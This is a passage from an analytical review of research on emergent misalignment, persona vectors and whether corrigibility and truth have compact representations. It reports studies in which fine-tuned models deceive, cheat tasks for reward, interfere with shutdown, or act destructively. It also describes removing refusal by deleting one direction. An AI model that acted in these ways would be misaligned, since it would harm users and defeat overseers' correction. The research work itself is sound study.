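Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, while a copy trained on secure code did not. The effect also largely disappeared when the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security course. The code was nearly identical with or without this explanation, so the spread must depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

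*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites two rates of misaligned answers from the original study, 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting results.

Insecure code is a fairly unreliable trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of 12 open models. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original code datasets. Contrary to the original result, the model gave more misaligned answers after training on the security-course version (4.5% to 8.0%) than after training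 on the plain one (1.8% to 5.2%).

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Every incorrect dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct versions did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This counts against the theory in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow training mostly erodes the directions responsible for safe behaviour, although Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more.

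Newer models may be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but the other six showed no consistent trend.

### How far the direction is shared

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) subtracted a misaligned model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned. Ablating the direction from models trained on other bad datasets made them behave better. The cosine similarities between directions from different datasets were mostly above 0.8.

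This is what we would expect if misalignment had a compact core, but the datasets were all bad advice in a similar format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied data:

| Training data | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
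| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |

The unpopular tastes include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so training data doesn't have to be harmful to produce the shared direction. Rewriting medical advice as code keeps the content but lowers the cosine a lot. Part of this drop may come from the method. A model trained on code may also write code when it misbehaves, so the difference in means would include the contrast between code and prose.

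Li and colleagues also ablated directions in the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Removing a direction unrelated to misalignment should make little difference, so the code direction may contain something that helps to keep the model well behaved. We would need the results for random directions to know whether the increase is specific to this one.

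The spread is uneven even within one model. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they chose the best layer for each combination and averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. For the advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully.

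The effects of fine-tuning could spread unevenly even if it moves activations along the same direction for every prompt, because it could move them further for prompts that resemble the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for a shared direction. After fine-tuning, activations for unrelated test prompts had shifted in directions moderately to highly similar to those for training prompts.

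Models trained on different bad advice may also share some of the attention heads that produce the misbehaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads by how far they pushed activations along that copy's misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original output of each copy's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Restoring random sets of heads had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts. Some overlap in the rankings was also likely anyway, because the researchers computed all three directions from the same texts, written by the medical copy.

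### Why training would favour a shared direction

A simple model illustrates why gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, would spread what the network learns on a narrow task to other subjects. Suppose the network already has a general direction for bad advice and another for bad medical advice. Moving an activation by 1 along the general direction raises the log-odds of a bad answer by 3 in every subject, while the same move along the medical direction raises them by 1, and only for medical questions.

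Fine-tuning on bad medical advice moves activations by p along the general direction and q along the medical one, so the log-odds of a bad medical answer rise by 3p + q. Gradient descent changes p and q in proportion to their effect on the loss. As the loss depends only on 3p + q, p grows three times as fast as q. The table compares three ways to raise the medical log-odds by 6:

| Solution | p | q | Size of change | Rise for medicine | Rise for finance |
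|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical direction only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| General direction only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient descent | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6 | 5.4 |

All three solutions fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent finds the one that needs the smallest change. That solution carries 90% of the effect over to finance, although no training example mentions money.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that the general solution is more efficient than the narrow one (it achieves more for a change of a given size) and more stable (it holds up better when the weights are disturbed). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around this by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of their 29 schedules combined an equally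 low training loss with better behaviour elsewhere, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

The same reasoning suggests how to limit the spread. The online post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that adding simple system prompts to the training examples makes the misbehaviour generalise less. Suppose such a prompt gives the model a third direction, with an influence of 3, that is active only when the prompt is present. Gradient descent then makes much of the change along that direction, and without the prompt, the effect on finance falls from 90% to 47% of the effect on medicine.

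However, we can't tell how many dimensions a concept has from how far fine-tuning spreads, because spread depends on how strongly the general directions affect the output compared with the specific ones. If the model had two general directions with an influence of 3 each, 95% of the effect would carry over, slightly more than with one. If the general direction had an influence of 1 and the medical direction had an influence of 3, only 10% would carry over.

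Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before it became detectably misaligned. In the simple model, the general direction moves from the first step, but answers outside the training task may not change much until that task is almost learned. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer start at −2 for medicine and −6 for finance. Once training has raised the medical log-odds by 4, the model gives bad medical answers 88% of the time and bad financial ones only 8% of the time. After a rise of 6, the figures are 98% and 35%.

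OpenAI's results fit this explanation. A latent associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Nadaf's results fit less well. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, but a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed it slightly more, so the early push isn't specific to bad data.

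### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination under one method

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to evil, sycophancy (a form of deference) and hallucination (making things up). The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The trait's persona vector is the difference in means between responses that show the trait and responses that don't.

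The researchers then fine-tuned models and measured how far their activations moved along each trait's vector. This movement correlated strongly with how much the models later showed the trait. A single direction can therefore track how fine-tuning changes both an epistemic trait, hallucination, and a value-laden one, so the study gives no sign that hallucination is represented more compactly.

It doesn't show that the traits are equally compact either, because the method gives each trait one vector. That vector may also cover only part of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts the responses used to build the evil vector by motive and finds that few involve idealism or wounded pride. Emotional validation is similarly rare among the responses used to build the sycophancy vector. To compare how compact the traits are, researchers could build separate vectors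 for several kinds of evil and several kinds of hallucination, then test whether fine-tuning on one kind moves the others.

The traits also don't change independently. Chen and colleagues found that training a model on invalid maths solutions made it more inclined towards evil, so errors of reasoning in the data affected a moral trait.

### Training on falsehoods

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, followed up that finding by training on false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from mild (the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid) to extreme (it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico). Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest maths errors, and to more than 60% after training on the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the model believed the answers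 before training, the more misaligned it became.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model on one of 12 false claims about current events. They used two versions of the training data. The first came from a model told to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and the second came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The story version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. With the first version, models tended to be more misaligned when a truth probe still favored the true fact more strongly (a correlation of 0.96).

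Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from the model stating what it still represents as false. If so, what spreads is closer to dishonesty, which partly means breaking a norm, than to error. But the truth probe results conflict. With single facts, misalignment was highest when the probe still scored the truth well above the falsehood. In the first experiment, the probe became worse at separating false answers from true ones as wrongness and misalignment increased, and only the model's multiple-choice answers still clearly favoured the truth.

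An obvious error may also suggest a different kind of speaker, since someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or trolling. OpenAI's study found the opposite pattern, with slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, possibly because its grader treated absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Both versions of the false single-fact data scored higher than true data on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two versions scored about the same, although one caused more misalignment.

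### How honesty and dishonesty spread

Training on narrow errors can also make models less honest in general. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* using MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on wrong maths instead of correct maths, its honesty score on one part of MASK fell from 56.9 to 34.3. Training on wrong medical answers lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0. But wrong maths did not reduce honesty on another part of MASK, about disinformation. On a different benchmark, the model trained on severely insecure code was deceptive 26.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the original model.

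Dishonesty and broader misalignment are partly separable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, well above its original level. But 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned, so a lack of honesty along this direction can't account for all the misalignment.

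Training for honesty can spread too. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors when asked, and they became more honest about other matters. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers used questions that a model consistently got wrong. Most of the wider honesty disappeared when they trained it to give admissions that matched the facts but contradicted its beliefs, and much of it came back when the admissions matched its beliefs but not the facts.

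Together with *Knowingly Wrong*, this suggests that the relation between a model's statements and its beliefs generalises more than the accuracy of the statements does. It doesn't show that models represent truth compactly, because a model could learn a general habit of saying what it believes while representing truth in medicine and truth in arithmetic along different directions.

### A value, a character or a tone?

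The direction that moves in emergent misalignment might represent a type of speaker, such as a villain, or a tone, such as sarcasm, rather than harm or wrongness. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the spread comes from a change in character, not from wrong content.

OpenAI's findings support this reading. Wang and colleagues looked for SAE latents that became more active when fine-tuning made GPT-4o misaligned, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others activate on sarcasm or satire. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open models and traced them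 to web pages about villains and domination.

The latents also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent makes it recommend more illegal acts but doesn't reduce its accuracy, while steering with a sarcasm latent does. Models trained on different bad datasets activate different mixtures of the ten latents and misbehave in different ways. This is evidence against a single direction behind all emergent misalignment, although one direction alone can still induce much of it.

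Nadaf tested whether tone could explain the shared component by running the same 14-billion-parameter model on identical replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the replies were identical, their wording couldn't explain the difference in activations. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, extracted a small set of shared persona directions, and built style directions the same way from contrasts such as formal versus casual. About 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

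Tone in this sense is therefore only a small part of what the subjects share. Many of OpenAI's latents concern sarcasm, so contrasting sarcastic speakers with sincere ones would be a particularly useful version of the test. Some of the overlap between subjects may also come from the similar descriptions of the speaker in each.

Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But with the persona directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. The simple model above may explain this failure, because blocking its general direction leaves only the medical direction to reduce the loss, and learning starts ten times more slowly.

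Nadaf's test separates a speaker's character from tone but not from value, because reckless speakers also tend to cause harm. Researchers could compare a well-meaning speaker who gives dangerous advice by mistake with a malicious speaker who happens to give good advice. This should show whether a direction tracks the harm in the advice or the character of the speaker.

Li and colleagues argue against the character explanation. After fine-tuning, harmfulness depended on how close a prompt was to the training data, but when they instructed models to be evil, on average it did not. The average correlation for instructed models was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 (OLMo) to 0.69 (Gemma), so the instructed persona in OLMo behaved much like the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning might also strengthen a character more in some contexts than in others. Different training data may also produce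 different characters. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models trained on six datasets described and recognised themselves in distinct ways.

### Training on a direction itself

A developer can target a specific direction during fine-tuning instead of waiting to see which ones move. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The developer can penalise the model for expressing a concept, for example by subtracting a harm score from its reward, or for relying on the concept, in which case the model can still represent the concept.

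Suppose a model scores a reply as w·z, where z is the activation and w is a set of weights, and let v be a direction that represents sycophancy. Moving z by 1 along v changes the score by w·v. A penalty on (w·v)² pushes that change towards zero, so the model can still detect that a reply agrees with the user but no longer scores it higher for that reason. Fel and colleagues used a penalty of this kind while training models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on people's preferences between replies. The penalty made the models less sycophantic without any change to the preference data, whereas altering only the data or the training objective had failed.

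The researchers also used penalties on expression to reduce harmful replies and to stop models from cheating on tasks for a higher reward. The effect on cheating extended to another task. A difference-in-means direction from a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmful behaviour more than probes that the researchers kept updating, at the same level of usefulness. One direction can therefore be enough to change behaviour quite widely.

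The training can also change how the model represents the concept. The concept may move to another direction, disappear from the layer or remain only in a nonlinear form. For example, if harmful requests sit at −2 and 2 on a line and harmless ones at 0, linear probes fail because the two groups have the same average, but squaring the position separates them perfectly. In most of Fel and colleagues' experiments, a new linear probe could still read the concept after training. The original probe stayed largely reliable unless the training directly adjusted the weights to lower the probe's score.

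These experiments targeted harm, sycophancy and cheating, so they don't show whether truth would be easier to shape in this way. A comparable experiment on truth would penalise false statements using a truth direction from one subject, then measure accuracy in other subjects.

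## The argument from compactness to easier alignment

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice can make a model misbehave in many other ways, so a few well-chosen examples of good behaviour might improve a model just as widely. An argument from compactness to this hope needs four premises:

1. Models hold the target concept, such as truth, harm or corrigibility, compactly.
2. Models learn compact concepts from fewer examples.
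3. What a model learns from those examples holds in new situations.
4. The compact concept is the one we meant.

The argument also requires "compact" to mean the same thing throughout. Probing and steering studies measure compactness by counting directions, but the number of examples it takes to teach a concept depends more closely on the concept's description length.

### Which targets are compact

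Truth in plain statements comes closest to meeting the first premise. But erasing one kind of truth from Llama-3.3-70B left the other kinds readable, so truth as a whole needs several directions. For corrigibility, which many alignment proposals rely on, the only activation evidence is one small experiment that changed two of 84 answers.

If a direction that controls behaviour represents a character or a tone, training against it would do little about a well-meaning model that gives dangerous advice by mistake. This weakens one possible defence of the argument, which is that developers only need a direction that controls behaviour, and that emergent misalignment shows such directions exist.

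### How many examples a concept needs

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* supports the second premise with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a machine can learn a task by watching an expert. Their algorithm assumes that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of k features. For a driver, the features might include collisions and the choice of lane. The algorithm doesn't know the weights. To do almost as well as the expert, it is enough to see m demonstrations, where

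m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for ten features (20 million × ln 400) and about 21 billion for a thousand (2 billion × ln 40,000). The post concludes that learning complex values from so many samples would be hopeless, but learning low-dimensional ones might be feasible.

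The formula doesn't support this conclusion because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum needed. The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. The reward for one step can be as high as 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which divides both numbers of demonstrations by 10,000.

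The gap between ten and a thousand features also nearly disappears in a later analysis. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is a third of ε if there are no other sources of error. They believe that this bound on demonstrations also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

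The two bounds differ because they measure error differently. Abbeel and Ng require the learner's feature estimates to be close to the true values in Euclidean distance, so each estimate has to become more precise as the number of features, k, grows. But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. If each of 100 features is off by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.1, but the reward is off by at most 0.01.

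| Bound | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

In practice, the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration. In a grid world with 64 regions that might contain rewards, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. It needed even fewer when the researchers told it which regions, typically about six, contained rewards. This is some evidence that fewer features make learning easier, but the researchers had to tell the learner which features mattered.

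That list is also why we can't infer k from probe results. In the formula, k is the number of features that the designer has already defined and can measure in every state. Suppose we found a harm direction in Llama and used it as the only reward feature. Then k would be 1 and the learner would have almost nothing left to learn, but only because we had assumed that the direction matches what we mean by harm. The formula doesn't cover the hard part, which is finding a feature that does match.

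Other theoretical results have the same limitation. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of samples needed to recover a reward function grows at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of states. This bound depends on the number of states, not on how a model represents values. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that aligning an AI to all human values won't work, while a small set of values in strict order of priority can avoid the problem, though again a designer chooses the set.

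The post also proposes an experiment. If people's values have about ten dimensions, predictions of their judgements should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons between pairs of options. But predictions would also level off early if the questions covered a narrow subject, no matter how complicated the person's values were.

### What pretraining has already paid for

A standard result in learning theory gives a better version of the second premise. Suppose a learner considers only rules that take L bits to specify, given everything it already knows. There are at most 2^L of them. A rule that is wrong in a fraction r of cases will fit m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − r)^m. The chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore at most 2^L × (1 − r)^m, and this is below δ once

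m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/r

With r and δ both at 0.05, a 20-bit rule needs about 340 examples and a 2,000-bit rule about 28,000.

The second premise is plausible for pretrained models because of the phrase "given everything it already knows". A model trained on a large part of the internet may need very few extra bits to connect its existing representation of harm to refusal, even if describing harm from scratch would take an enormous number. But the premise is just as plausible for the concept of an elephant, so it gives truth no special advantage over harm. It depends on whether pretraining has already produced the concept in a form that further training can easily use.

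### Whether the lesson holds in new situations

This result applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is also limited to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and they say their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

Suppose a driver cares only about avoiding collisions, and in every demonstration the right lane is empty and the driver stays in it. A learner that rewards avoiding collisions and a learner that rewards being in the right lane will both imitate the driver perfectly. On a road with a stopped lorry in the right lane, the second learner will drive into it. Each learner uses a single feature, so compactness gives no reason to prefer the correct one, and more demonstrations on the same road won't help distinguish them.

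For corrigibility, one reply is that the system might help correct small mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants. If the agent is corrigible, it knows that the overseer would want it to have a more accurate one, so it helps to fix the error. Christiano calls corrigibility a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers would only have to get a system close enough to corrigible, and it would then become more so over time.

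Arbital is more cautious about relying on a principle learned in training. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then apply the same principle in extreme and unforeseen ways once it is more capable than they are, and this seems hard to test for beforehand. Arbital therefore recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, and treating general corrigibility as a second line of defence.

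Christiano expects the principle to shape how the agent reasons, not to be a rule that the agent consciously considers and might reinterpret. But he grants that learned corrigibility can fail to be robust and can't adequately protect against such failures. This is a large concession, because the third premise is that what the model learned is robust.

The basin picture also assumes that a small error in training produces a small departure from corrigibility. A critic of Harms's version points out that a small change to a network can greatly change its behaviour, and that becoming slightly more corrigible might require a very different network. Christiano agrees that some small changes to a mind would be disastrous, and hopes to design agents in which those changes are unlikely.

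Existing models provide some evidence. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quotes a prediction that an AI will by default look for ways to prevent its shutdown once it realises that it runs on a computer and that being switched off would stop it from acting. The commenter points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, seems to understand this, and asks whether anyone expects it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. This is a fair objection to the prediction's timing, but it doesn't show that models accept correction in general. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism.

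### Does corrigibility have a simple core?

Arbital suggests that an AI could reason about itself as its programmers do. It would conclude that it is incomplete, that its design may contain mistakes, and that it should check drastic plans with the people trying to correct it. This reasoning does not depend on the details of what humans value, so the core of corrigibility might be the same if aliens were building the AI, or if one AI were building another.

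Christiano shares much of this intuition but takes "simple" to mean easy to learn rather than easy to write down. For example, it should be much easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a good deception. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that will matter in analysing AI systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values, but doubts that a system can learn it from examples labelled by people. He compares the problem to building a superintelligence that permanently believes 51 is prime but is otherwise rational. Such a mind is easy to describe, but 51 is 3 × 17, so anything that makes the system better at arithmetic threatens the belief, and labelled examples of what people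 would do if 51 were prime are unlikely to protect it. Yudkowsky thinks deference has a similar problem, because an agent is less able to achieve almost any goal when others can redirect it. As the agent gets better at planning, it finds more reasons not to defer.

If Yudkowsky is right, a concept with a short description can still be hard to learn, because the bound based on description length doesn't show that training will find the short rule or keep it. Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only overriding goal, which in theory removes the conflict with other goals. In practice, developers train models on tasks and on text written by people with many goals of their own, so it is hard to see how they would check that no competing goal had formed.

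Other critics doubt that the core is simple. One commenter on Harms's proposal argued that if corrigibility includes obedience, it is at least as complex as human preferences, because following an instruction well requires knowing what the person wants. Harms replied that obedience is a consequence of corrigibility, not part of its definition. An AI that aims to give its principal control over what it does will follow instructions, because following them gives the principal that control.

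Harms illustrates the difference with the example of Alice, who eats ice cream when she is sad. On a sad day, she sends her AI agent to buy groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. An agent that shared all of Alice's values would buy ice cream, but a corrigible agent wouldn't, because she didn't ask for it. The corrigible choice requires much less knowledge of Alice's tastes, which supports Harms's view that corrigibility is simpler than full alignment with someone's values.

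But Harms accepts that simple versions of the goal can go badly wrong. An AI that wants its principal to get what they want could manipulate them into wanting something easy to provide. Ruling this out requires the value judgements about legitimate influence that Harms's formula lacks. Harms has since found that the formula could also give an agent an incentive to ruin the universe. Nobody has yet written down a simple core, though these problems don't prove that none exists.

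*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* raises a related problem for Christiano's plan to train AI by breaking tasks into small pieces. People have knowledge they can't put into words and may be able to use only when they see a whole task. An overseer who sees only the pieces loses some of this knowledge, and the post expresses doubt that the overseer would still understand corrigibility well enough. If corrigibility had a very simple core, this loss would probably matter much less.

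### Natural abstractions

The fourth premise is that a model's compact concept matches ours. It might if the concept is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. Many kinds of mind would share such abstractions. As Wentworth summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are of this kind. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel. Describing all its atoms precisely would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a few numbers describing properties such as its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it affects the rest of a car.

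Truth is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than values are. Whether Chicago is in Canada affects flights, taxes and elections, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so minds with very different goals would all have reason to get it right. By contrast, whether it is rude to arrive an hour late for dinner depends on the people at the table. The truth of a sentence is slightly different from the fact it describes, but a mind that reads both accurate and inaccurate text has good reason to track which sentences are true as well.

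According to AISafety.info, a specific moral system, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but some of the things that human values depend on may be. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* is more doubtful. Short summaries work well in most sciences, but the commenter sees the social sciences as an exception, and thinks human values and corrigibility are more like what social scientists study than what physicists study.

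However, a model that represents people's values can predict them better. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, a clear representation of people's ideals makes it easier to predict what they will say when they struggle to describe those ideals. This argument applies especially well to language models, because they first learn to predict human writing.

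Yudkowsky objects that the boundaries of some concepts depend on the mind that uses them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified. He said that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment. But "easy to understand" depends on the mind doing the understanding, and an AI for which nothing takes effort in the human sense may have no such concept. He thinks that human values and corrigibility also depend heavily on the thinker's own internals.

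For a language model, though, how people's minds work is part of the environment. It can learn which explanations people find easy, much as it learns where Chicago is, without having that reaction itself. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but it suggests that the model will represent what particular people value. Since those people disagree, it may learn many descriptions of values instead of a single concept of goodness.

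Wentworth later questioned whether corrigibility depends on the thinker's internals, because it resembles how agents treat instrumental goals, which they pursue only for the sake of something else. Someone who opens a door on the way to the kitchen doesn't go back to reopen it if another person shuts it behind them. An AI that treated all its tasks this way would have little reason to resist a change of plan. If this is the core of corrigibility, any mind that makes plans might already have the concept. The idea is promising but needs evidence from real models.

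AISafety.info reports that very different AI systems develop basically the same abstractions, and increasingly so as they become more capable. For language models, this is weaker evidence than it sounds that every mind would find those abstractions useful. The models learn from much the same human text, so they could all be picking up human concepts from it.

### When a neighbouring concept fits better

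Even if a model has the right concept, training may teach it to use a similar one instead. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 answers as good or bad, and mistakenly label 50 confident falsehoods as good. A model that scores answers by their truth will match 950 labels, while a model that predicts what reviewers approve of can match all 1,000. If the model already represents both truth and approval as single directions, training will favour approval. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers will strengthen that tendency.

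Truth has the same problem, even though it is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. When Gemma's truth direction reversed on "opposite day", the answer that fit the conversation differed from the true one. Representing both would help a model predict text.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an exact match may not be necessary. A slightly wrong concept is most dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, and developers don't have to build systems like that. This lowers the standard for the fourth premise, especially for AI of intermediate ability. But developers would also have to teach the system to keep its ambitions limited, and verify that it does.

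### Having a concept and acting on it

The four premises do not include the claim that the model will act on the concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a mind uses, not what it wants. An actor can play a murderer convincingly by understanding the motive without sharing it. Language models can likewise represent an action as wrong and still take it, as Mythos 5 did when it acted destructively.

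The same knowledge can serve opposite purposes. Christiano describes an agent that chooses actions by predicting how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the agent accurately predicts that the overseer would object to a manipulative plan, it rejects the plan. An agent that chooses actions by another standard could use the same prediction to decide which plans to hide.

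AISafety.info suggests that if advanced systems represent a good target simply, developers could align them by finding that representation and forming a goal from it. Compactness should make the representation easier to find, since there are fewer directions to locate, but forming the goal is a separate problem. Although Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about natural abstractions, neither expects ordinary training to aim an AI reliably at a chosen target. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy by penalising a model's reliance on one direction. This is encouraging evidence that developers can change how a model uses a concept, but it doesn't show that the change would survive in a much more capable system.

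A behaviour that depends on very few directions is also easy to remove. Deleting a single direction stops many chat models from refusing harmful requests, and anyone who can edit a model's weights can make that change permanent.
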